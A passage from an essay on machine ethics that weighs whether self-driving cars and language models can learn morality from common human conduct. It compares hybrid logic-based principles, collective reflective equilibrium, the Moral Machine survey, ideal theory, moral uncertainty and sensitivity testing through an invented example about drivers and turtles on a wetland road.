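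The simple version can give badly wrong answers. In 1838, Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote, a case that Kim and colleagues use to warn against deciding moral questions by counting votes. If each delegate had a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, and nothing else favoured either side, the odds that the majority was right would be $1.5^{32}$, or about 430,000 to 1. The calculation fails because the delegates shared the prejudices of their time, so their judgments were not independent.

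Everyday actions are even less independent than votes in a secret ballot, because people can see what others do. If 100 pedestrians copy the first one, their 101 acts reflect only one person's judgement. The theorem also assumes that people are trying to choose the correct option. A man who hurries past someone in a doorway may just be trying to reach his appointment, so his behaviour doesn't show whether he thinks he ought to stop.

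Some biases may affect the whole species. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss the argument that evolution shaped people's values to help them reproduce, not to help them discover moral truths. They compare this to learning that someone gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Your belief might still be true, but you would have lost your reason for holding it. If evolution affected everyone's moral beliefs in this way, collecting data from more countries would not make those beliefs independent evidence, because they would all share the same influence. Dale and Saad acknowledge that such arguments are extremely controversial. One common reply is that the same reasoning would undermine many beliefs that nobody is willing to give up.

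### Morality as convention

Some philosophers reject the assumption behind all of this, that right and wrong are independent of what the group thinks or does. In the 1970s, the American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that morality arises when a group of people implicitly agree on how to treat one another. He used this view to explain why most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong expect to give more help than they receive, so the group agrees to only a weaker duty to help.

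If Harman is right, facts about a society are partly what make its moral judgements true. Customs would then be better evidence of right and wrong than they are on Williams's view. Etiquette clearly works this way. As Dale and Saad point out, people's attitudes determine the facts about etiquette, and different attitudes would have produced different facts.

Even so, people's conduct can differ from what they have agreed to. Most people in a town might walk past someone who has collapsed, yet be furious if they collapsed and others walked past them. Their anger would suggest that the town has an agreement to help, which most of its residents break. A machine that learned only from their conduct would miss this agreement. An agreement can also fail to protect those who had no say in it, such as enslaved people, young children or animals. A defender of Harman's view can accept that members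 of another group would judge the agreement by different standards, but the designer must still decide which group's agreement the machine should follow.

Custom can matter without making morality relative, as Kim and colleagues show with a traffic example. In some places, drivers pull out of a side street into moving traffic without waiting for a gap. Drivers on the main road expect this and make room. Where they don't expect it, the same manoeuvre could cause a crash. The principle that drivers should not endanger others applies in both places, but local habits determine which acts are dangerous. A self-driving car therefore needs to learn those habits, even if its designer gives popular moral opinion no weight. Observation serves the same purpose in the hybrid method that Kim and colleagues propose.

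### Respect for common-sense morality

Philosophers may respect ordinary moral judgement without thinking that custom determines morality. Kant objected to basing morality on examples, but he thought that ordinary people could judge practical moral questions as well as any philosopher, and perhaps more reliably, because philosophers confuse themselves with irrelevant considerations. He added that people's desires easily lead their judgement astray, so it still needs the support of moral philosophy.

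In 1930, the British philosopher W. D. Ross compared the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people to the observations that a science depends on. A theory of astronomy has to fit what astronomers see, although they may sometimes discard an observation as a mistake. In the same way, we would have good reason to doubt a moral theory that permitted torture for fun, however elegant it was. Williams relies on convictions of this kind when he lists past atrocities, and so does Norcross in his example of Fred and the puppies. A designer who gave ordinary judgement no weight would find it hard to recognise any machine's behaviour as a mistake.

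Kim and colleagues are more cautious. They cite research showing that irrelevant details can sway people's moral intuitions, and that professional ethicists' intuitions differ little from everyone else's. The second finding weakens the case for relying on experts' intuitions and suggests that a designer who consults the public instead of ethicists may not lose much.

This defence supports the judgement reading of the majority premise much better than it supports learning from conduct. But people's conduct can corrupt their judgement, since they often make excuses for what they have already done, as Kim and colleagues note. A designer should therefore expect people to answer less reliably about practices they benefit from than about practices in which they have no stake.

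### When common conduct is evidence

Common conduct is evidence that an act is right if the act would be less likely to become common if it were wrong. Probability theory expresses this as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{the act is common}\mid \text{it is right})}{P(\text{the act is common}\mid \text{it is wrong})}$$

Suppose a designer initially thinks that an act is as likely to be right as wrong. If 90 per cent of right acts of that kind become common but only 30 per cent of wrong ones do, learning that the act is common makes the odds 3 to 1 that it is right. If 90 per cent of both right and wrong acts become common, learning that the act is common leaves the odds even.

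The ratio is likely to be high when people give something up to act as they do. In the wallet experiment, 72 per cent of employees reported the wallets with the most money, although they could have kept it. It is hard to explain why so many reported them unless they saw a good reason to. The ratio is also likely to be high when the people an act harms can object and make others stop. For example, people complain when someone pushes into the queue ahead of them. If a habit survives years of such complaints, that is some evidence that it is right.

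When an act is convenient and its victims can't object, people are about as likely to do it if it is wrong as if it is right, so its being common is little evidence that it is right. People in a hurry tend to walk past an unconscious person whether or not they ought to stop. Most shoppers will buy the cheaper chicken whether or not the farm treated it well. Such habits can last for centuries without good grounds, as slavery did.

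If 72 people in 100 return a wallet full of cash and 72 in 100 hurry past a man in a doorway who may need help, the formula for ethics shaping treats both majorities as equally strong evidence of what is right. A designer therefore needs to know why an act is common before treating it as a sign of what is right.

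## How to choose a framework's factual and moral assumptions

A designer who can't treat common conduct as proof of what is right needs another way to choose a machine's assumptions. One way to compare the available methods is to apply each to the assumption that ordinary drivers treat animals on the road acceptably. A company that trained a self-driving car on records of human driving would rely on this assumption.

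The assumption that most drivers act ethically toward animals combines a factual claim with a moral one. The factual claim is that few drivers try to hit animals, as the decoy experiment in Ontario suggests, that most avoid an animal when they easily can, and that hardly any slow down at dusk in case one appears. The moral claim is that this behavior is good enough.

An invented example makes the moral claim easier to test. Suppose a road runs past a wetland for three kilometres. Driving this stretch at 60 kilometres an hour instead of 80 adds 45 seconds to a trip and saves one turtle in every 1,000 trips. Ordinary drivers stay at 80. If they all slowed down, they would together spend 12.5 hours for each turtle they saved.

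### Formal principles and observed facts

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose a hybrid approach in which the designer takes moral principles from ethical theory, not from data, and writes them in formal logic. Each principle implies what they call a test proposition, a factual claim that must be true for a planned act to be ethical. The approach uses observation only to establish whether this claim is true.

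What they evaluate is an "action plan", which pairs an act with the agent's reasons for it. If $C(a)$ stands for the reasons that apply to agent $a$, and $A(a)$ for the act, the plan is

$$C(a)\Rightarrow_a A(a)$$

The arrow means that the agent regards the reasons as justifying the act. An ethical plan has to satisfy three principles:

- Generalisation: the agent can rationally believe that the reasons would still apply if everyone who had them did the same thing.
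- Utility: the agent can rationally believe that the act produces at least as much total utility, such as happiness, as any available alternative that satisfies the other two principles.
- Autonomy: the agent does not have to regard the plan as incompatible with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent.

One of their derivations concerns an ambulance driver who plans to use the siren and lights whenever they would shorten the trip, even if nobody is ill. The generalisation principle gives the test proposition

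$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x)\big)\wedge C(a)\wedge A(a)\Big)$$

Here $P$ means "it is physically possible that" and $\Diamond_a$ means "agent $a$ can rationally believe that". The driver must be able to rationally believe that every ambulance could use its siren on every trip the siren would shorten, and that the siren would still shorten this trip. If most motorists would ignore sirens that sounded all the time, the siren would stop saving time, so the test proposition is false and the plan is unethical. A plan to use the siren only in emergencies could pass. The designer needs to know how motorists would react to constant sirens, but not whether they think constant sirens are wrong.

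The ordinary driver on the wetland road plans to stay at 80 because it saves 45 seconds. This plan easily passes the generalisation test, since nearly everyone already follows it and it still saves 45 seconds.

It probably passes the autonomy test too. Kim and colleagues discuss a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car that another car is following closely. If the first driver doesn't brake, the pedestrian can't carry out any plan that requires staying alive. A collision with the car behind isn't certain, so braking doesn't violate that driver's autonomy, and the first driver must brake. But the argument requires the pedestrian to have plans, and a plan in this sense requires reasons that the agent consciously uses to justify a choice. A turtle presumably has no such reasons. A cat might gain some indirect protection if the driver knew its owner planned to take it to the vet the next day.

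The answer then depends on the utility principle. Ordinary drivers may be acting wrongly if "total utility" includes the turtle's, but not if it includes only people's. The logic makes it easy to find the assumption that matters, but the designer still has to decide whether to accept it.

Critics can object that the approach just moves the disagreement to the choice of principles, which Kim and colleagues say they do not try to defend in detail. Kim and colleagues reply that they only want to show how principles and observations can work together, and that their three principles needn't be the only ones. A designer could add one about suffering, for example. This reply is fair, and the approach has the advantage of letting critics see which principle to dispute, whereas with ethics shaping they would have to find the moral assumption behind a set of frequencies.

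A more specific weakness of the autonomy test is that braking passes as long as the car behind could possibly stop in time, even if this is improbable. That possibility would be a strange reason to brake in front of a coach full of people that probably couldn't stop in time. The utility principle can't correct the result, because it compares only acts that satisfy the other principles.

Designers also have to describe their plans honestly. An ambulance company could write a plan to use the siren "on Tuesdays, in vehicle 12", which would still work if everyone with those reasons followed it. Kim and colleagues rule this out by requiring a plan to state the most general reasons that the agent takes as justifying the act, though someone still has to judge what those reasons are.

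The method also requires engineers to build the part of the machine that makes ethical decisions from explicit if–then rules. Kim and colleagues point out that an ordinary car already runs on more than 100,000 lines of code, and that engineers can extract approximate rules from a system that learned from data. Using explicit rules is more promising for a car's response to sirens than for a language model that answers questions on every subject.

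### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium starts from people's moral judgements but doesn't treat any of them as final. The philosopher John Rawls outlined the idea in 1951. A person begins with considered judgements about particular cases, which are judgements made with knowledge of the relevant facts and without obvious bias, and looks for principles that explain them. If a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises whichever seems less credible, and continues until the principles and judgements fit together. In the "wide" version, they must also fit background theories, such as what biologists know about pain in reptiles.

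Suppose someone believes that drivers do nothing wrong by staying at 80 past the wetland, and that people should take precautions against causing serious injury when the burden is small. If a 45-second delay is a small burden and a crushed turtle is a serious injury, these beliefs conflict. The person could limit the principle to injuries to people, but then it would no longer explain why they think it wrong to leave a dog in a hot car to avoid a minute's inconvenience. They could instead decide that turtles matter less than dogs, that 45 seconds on every trip isn't a small burden, or that ordinary drivers should slow down.

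People who start from different judgements may reach different views, which is a problem for anyone writing a single policy. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose a collective version of reflective equilibrium. Researchers collect the public's attitudes and screen out unreliable ones. Policymakers, working with ethicists and other experts, then compare the remaining attitudes with rival moral theories. An attitude carries more weight if several theories support it, but policymakers should dismiss it if it conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is.

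#### The Moral Machine survey

Savulescu and colleagues apply their method to the Moral Machine, an online survey by Edmond Awad and colleagues that collected more than 40 million responses. Participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. Their strongest preference was for sparing people over animals, followed by more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also preferred to spare law-abiding people, people of high social status, people of a healthy weight, and women. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

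Screening the data means checking whether participants misunderstood the question, whether their answers depend on its wording or their mood, and whether they act differently from what they say. In an earlier survey of about 2,000 responses, 76 per cent of participants said they would prefer cars that saved the most lives. But on a scale of 1 to 100, they rated their willingness to buy a car at 50 if it protected them and their families, and at 19 if it would sacrifice them.

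The Moral Machine's participants chose to take part, and many were men in their twenties and thirties. Savulescu and colleagues are still fairly confident in the results, because the nearly 500,000 people who gave personal details had similar preferences whatever their age, sex, income or politics. The results were also the same whether participants saw pictures or written descriptions. But people who choose to judge imaginary car crashes may still differ from everyone else in other ways that the survey didn't record.

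Moral theories don't support the preference for sparing women. Kantians reject it because everyone has equal dignity. Rawls's followers imagine choosing a rule without knowing who they will turn out to be, and someone who didn't know their own sex would want an equal chance of being spared. Utilitarians would need evidence that sex reliably affects how much well-being a person has to lose.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving overruled more of the public's preferences. According to Savulescu and colleagues, its report strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", including age, gender and physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. A car that followed this rule could not act on the public's preference for sparing women, the young or people of a healthy weight.

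The collective method sometimes conflicts with the German rule. In a later paper, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu argues that utilitarians and Rawls's followers both have reason to save a 20-year-old, who might live another 60 years, over a 60-year-old, who might live another 20. The public also prefers to save the young, and he treats this agreement as support for giving them priority. The German commission treats age as irrelevant. A carmaker would have to decide whether two theories and a popular preference outweigh a principle of equal treatment.

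Survey designers sometimes exclude some of the public's preferences by choosing what to ask. The Moral Machine survey didn't ask about race, and Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that leaving it out "becomes an ethical choice". The choice was sensible, but it means the results are neither a complete record of people's preferences nor the product of a moral theory.

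#### Applying it to animals on the road

The preference for sparing people over animals does not show that the public approves of ordinary driving. Someone who would save a person at an animal's expense might also spend 45 seconds to save a turtle. To find out what the public thinks, researchers would need to tell people how many animals the precaution would save, then ask about the precaution itself.

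If most people still approved of ordinary driving, the theories would probably disagree with one another. Utilitarians who count animals' suffering would favour any precaution that prevented more harm than it caused. A Kantian who thinks that only rational beings have dignity could accept ordinary driving, as long as it didn't make drivers callous. Followers of Rawls would have to decide whether someone choosing a rule might turn out to be a turtle. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready procedure for cases where some theories support a common attitude and others reject it. Their method can therefore rule out aiming at turtles, which hardly anyone defends, but it may not settle whether drivers should slow down.

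#### Whether the judgements deserve any weight

Peter Singer has long criticised this kind of reasoning. He argued that people's judgements about cases are likely to derive from "discarded religious systems" and old customs, and suggested ignoring those judgements altogether. Making prejudices consistent with each other does not stop them from being prejudices. Savulescu and colleagues partly agree, and say that future generations may also see the priority people give to humans over animals as a prejudice.

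They answer that moral theories also rely on intuitions, usually those of a few philosophers, so ignoring the public would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". This is a good reason not to exclude the public, but it doesn't show that coherence leads to the truth. Savulescu also concedes that it is "not exactly clear" how to decide whether to revise the theory or the intuition when they conflict, so two careful committees could use the same survey and reach opposite conclusions.

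The method at least uses people's reasons as well as their votes. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare it with referendums in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, and say that referendums often give coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences. A vote on speed limits near wetlands wouldn't show whether opponents thought turtles don't matter or doubted that slowing down would help.

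Researchers are starting to apply related ideas to AI. Bauer (2026) advertised a job with a national programme in Singapore that is named after collective reflective equilibrium and covers AI among other subjects. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li 2026) reviews proposals to record the reasons for people's preferences when training language models, so that others can judge whether a preference should become a rule. It also cites a 2024 study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI and arrived at different rules from those of developers. Averaging everyone's preferences could hide such differences.

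### Abstraction and idealisation

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes abstraction, which leaves a detail out, from idealisation, which assumes something false. A road map that omits trees is an abstraction, while one that shows a nonexistent bridge is an idealisation and may mislead drivers who rely on it. All reasoning involves abstraction, so O'Neill mainly warns against conclusions that depend on a false assumption.

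The best-known idealisation in political philosophy is Rawls's assumption of full compliance. In 1971 he worked out principles for a just society on the assumption that nearly everyone would obey them. He knew that real people don't, but he thought that describing a just society first would help people deal with injustice afterwards.

Wu and Lin's premise that most people act ethically resembles Rawls's assumption, but the idealisation is more dangerous in their method because it learns principles from how people behave, and bad behaviour can corrupt what it learns. Rawls didn't derive his principles from observing people, so their bad behaviour couldn't corrupt his principles.

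#### Criticisms of ideal theory

Even Rawls's use of full compliance has many critics. The philosopher Charles Mills argued in 2005 that theories about ideal societies draw attention away from the oppression in real ones. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, apply such criticisms to programs that make decisions about people. Researchers often describe a fair world, such as one in which men and women have equal rates of success, and then adjust a program to bring its results closer to that world. Fazelpour and Lipton identify three problems with this approach.

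First, the ideal may leave out some injustices. A judge who denies everyone parole, regardless of their cases, would pass a test that only checks whether groups are treated equally. The prisoners could still rightly complain that the judge ignored their rights.

Moving closer to the ideal can also make things worse. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with application records from a graduate programme in computer science. The selection algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates but could not consider gender directly. It therefore favoured applicants to subfields that more women had chosen in the past, such as human–computer interaction. This helped men who applied to those subfields and penalised women who applied to male-dominated ones such as machine learning, where women were most needed.

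Finally, an ideal doesn't show who should put an injustice right. If a school discriminated against someone, and an employer later relies on their exam results, measuring the final gap can't show how much responsibility the employer has.

All three problems can arise on the road. If a company's idea of good driving considers only people, it won't count dead frogs as a failure. If it assumes that everyone keeps a safe distance, it might program a car to brake hard for every squirrel, although real drivers often follow too closely. And if it assumes that everyone acts ethically, it will expect anyone who injures a deer to stop and call for help, so it will have no reason to consider what its car should do about a deer that an earlier driver hit and left.

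Assuming that ordinary drivers treat animals acceptably looks like an idealisation if it means they already take every reasonable precaution. A driver who rarely thinks about animals at dusk hasn't weighed the 45 seconds against the risk to a turtle. This criticism removes one reason for copying ordinary drivers, but it doesn't show how much care drivers should take.

#### Why people still use ideals

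Defenders of ideal theory can reply that people need some idea of a better world to improve this one. Scientists also idealise. For example, physics students ignore air resistance when they calculate the path of a ball, and the answer is often close enough.

Fazelpour and Lipton keep ideals but follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in treating each one as a hypothesis about how to solve a particular problem. People can revise it if it doesn't help in practice. A company might try the rule "slow down near wetlands at dusk", count the animals and collisions, and change the rule if cars behind kept crashing into the slower ones. Someone still has to decide which results count as an improvement.

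O'Neill's distinction between leaving something out and assuming something false is also less clear in a computer program than in an argument. A philosopher can write about road safety without mentioning turtles and leave open how much they matter. But if a car chooses its route and speed by adding up penalties, and there is none for hitting a turtle, the calculation gives the turtle's life a value of zero. A designer's omission can therefore amount to a false assumption.

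### Weaker assumptions and moral uncertainty

Designers may be able to avoid some moral disagreements by assuming less. For example, Singer and Tse ask readers to accept only that animals' interests matter to some extent. More people can accept this than a stronger claim, and it is still enough for much of their argument. Even the conservative philosopher Roger Scruton, who rejected animal rights, condemned factory farming.

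To use this method, a designer writes down the conclusion and the moral assumption behind it, then weakens the assumption until people with rival views accept it. If the conclusion still follows, the designer can stop arguing about the stronger version.

A modest moral assumption works well when a precaution takes almost no effort. If a car can steer round a turtle on an empty road in one second, anyone who gives the turtle's life more than trivial weight should want it to. A car trained to copy drivers who don't steer round turtles would fail to meet even this standard.

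Slowing down past the wetland is harder to justify. People who think animals matter to some extent may still deny that one turtle is worth 12.5 hours of human time. Critics can object that a weak assumption may support only a weak conclusion. Singer and Tse can reply that a modest rule that companies adopt does more good than a demanding one they ignore. But this reply defends the modest rule only as a strategy and gives no reason to think it is enough.

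#### Decisions under moral uncertainty

A designer who can't find a conclusion that every moral view supports can try to account for their uncertainty. One way is to estimate the probability that each view is correct, multiply it by how much is at stake on that view, and add up the results.

Suppose the designer gives three views about turtles the following probabilities.

| Value of a turtle's life, in human time | Probability that the view is correct | Contribution |
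|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 hours |
| 10 hours | 30% | 3 hours |
| 200 hours | 10% | 20 hours |

The total is 23 hours, which is more than the 12.5 hours it takes to save a turtle. The car should therefore slow down, even though the designer is 90 per cent confident in views on which slowing down isn't worth it.

Savulescu and colleagues suggest a different, collective method, in which a policy gains support under moral uncertainty when it fits more theories. Two of the three views here favour staying at 80, so a designer would copy ordinary drivers if they only counted views, but not if they also considered the stakes.

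A serious weakness of this calculation is that an unlikely view could determine what the machine does merely because the view is extreme. If the designer added a view on which a turtle's life is worth a million hours, and gave it a probability of one in 1,000, that view would contribute 1,000 hours and far outweigh everything else. The calculation also works only if every moral view can value a life in hours. Someone who thinks that killing for convenience is forbidden may reject any such value.

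Philosophers have proposed several ways around these problems. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord suggest rescaling some theories so that none dominates just because it uses bigger numbers. Others imagine a parliament where each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain with each other. These proposals make it harder for an extreme view to dominate the decision, but they can lead to different answers, so the designer must also choose between them. Nobody can measure the probability that a moral view is correct the way they can measure how often turtles cross a road.

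### Testing whether an assumption matters

Before spending years working out how much moral value a turtle has, a company can check whether changing that value would change how its self-driving cars behave. Engineers call this sensitivity testing. They vary one assumption across a plausible range, keep everything else the same, and see whether the machine's behaviour changes.

If a car can safely and reliably steer round a turtle in one second, it will do so whether the turtle's life is worth a minute or a year, so the company doesn't need to settle that disagreement. On the wetland road, the decision depends on both the value of a turtle's life and a factual assumption about how often slowing down saves one.

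| Trips for each turtle saved | Human time spent for each turtle saved |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 hours |
| 1,000 | 12.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 125 hours |
| 100,000 | 1,250 hours |

Suppose one engineer thinks saving a turtle's life is worth 10 hours of delay and another thinks it is worth 100. They disagree about whether a car should slow down if doing so saves a turtle every 1,000 trips. If it saves one every 100 trips, both should want the car to slow down, and if it saves one every 10,000, neither should. Measuring how often slowing down saves a turtle might therefore end their practical disagreement without changing either engineer's moral views.

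A company could test the assumption about ordinary drivers in the same way. It could train one version of a car on all its driving records and another only on those of drivers who slowed down near wildlife, then compare the two in a simulation. If they behaved alike, the assumption would be harmless for that car. Otherwise, the company would have to decide which drivers to copy. The result may depend heavily on the training method, since ethics shaping exaggerates small differences in what people do.

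#### Sensitivity tests for language models

Some recent experiments on language models are close to sensitivity tests. In the tractor game, for instance, models drove with and without a moral instruction, and the instruction made a large difference to how most of them drove.

But a language model may also respond to changes that shouldn't matter. Li cites a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues, which found that surveys of models' cultural values are unreliable. The results may reflect the test's design rather than any lasting feature of the model. She also cites a 2024 study in which models showed a coherent pattern of human-like values only when researchers described a person for them to imitate. Without that description, their apparent values depended on the prompt.

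Researchers therefore need to compare the effect of changing a moral assumption with the effect of a morally irrelevant change, such as rewording a sentence. If changing a model's instructions from "animals matter" to "animals don't matter" alters its behaviour no more than rewording does, the test shows little about the moral assumption. The tractor experiments included such a comparison, using irrelevant text.

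Sensitivity testing can't show which value is right. Two companies could find that the weight they give to animals changes how their cars drive, and still choose very different weights. The range of values tested can also hide a moral assumption. A company that tests only values between zero and one minute will find that its cars should never slow down near the wetland, and may wrongly conclude that the question doesn't matter.

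A company can answer the second criticism by publishing its range and letting outsiders test other values. Assumptions that matter only in combination are harder to deal with. Testing every combination of ten values for each of five assumptions would take 100,000 runs, which may be practical in a fast simulation but isn't on real roads.

### Who has to judge

The methods address different questions, so a designer can combine several. The table compares what each can rule out and whose judgement it depends on.

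| Method | What it can rule out | Who has to judge | Result for ordinary drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid approach | Plans that violate a stated principle, once the facts are known | Whoever chooses the principles and describes the plans | They pass, unless animals count in total utility |
| Collective reflective equilibrium | Popular attitudes that rest on bias, or that most serious moral theories reject | The public first, then policymakers and experts | Aiming at animals is wrong, but the theories disagree about staying at 80 |
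| Checking for idealisation | Conclusions that depend on something false about people | People who understand how the harm happens | They don't already take every reasonable precaution |
| Weakening the moral assumption | Conduct that is wrong on every view that gives animals some weight | People with rival moral views | They should take precautions that cost almost nothing |
| Weighing moral uncertainty | Acts that are too risky across all the views considered | Whoever sets the probabilities and compares the stakes | They should slow down, on the invented figures |
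| Sensitivity testing | Arguments about assumptions that don't affect behaviour | Whoever chooses the range of values | It depends on how many animals they would save and how much those animals matter |

With most of these methods, a company could make the important judgements itself. It could choose principles that ignore animals, give a low probability to views on which they matter, or test a narrow range of values. It would have a financial reason to do so, because slower cars may attract fewer customers. The collective method gives the public a larger role, but it can only survey people, who benefit from faster driving, and not the turtles. Even with advice from experts on animal behaviour, people would have to decide how much a turtle's life should count against 45 seconds of their time.
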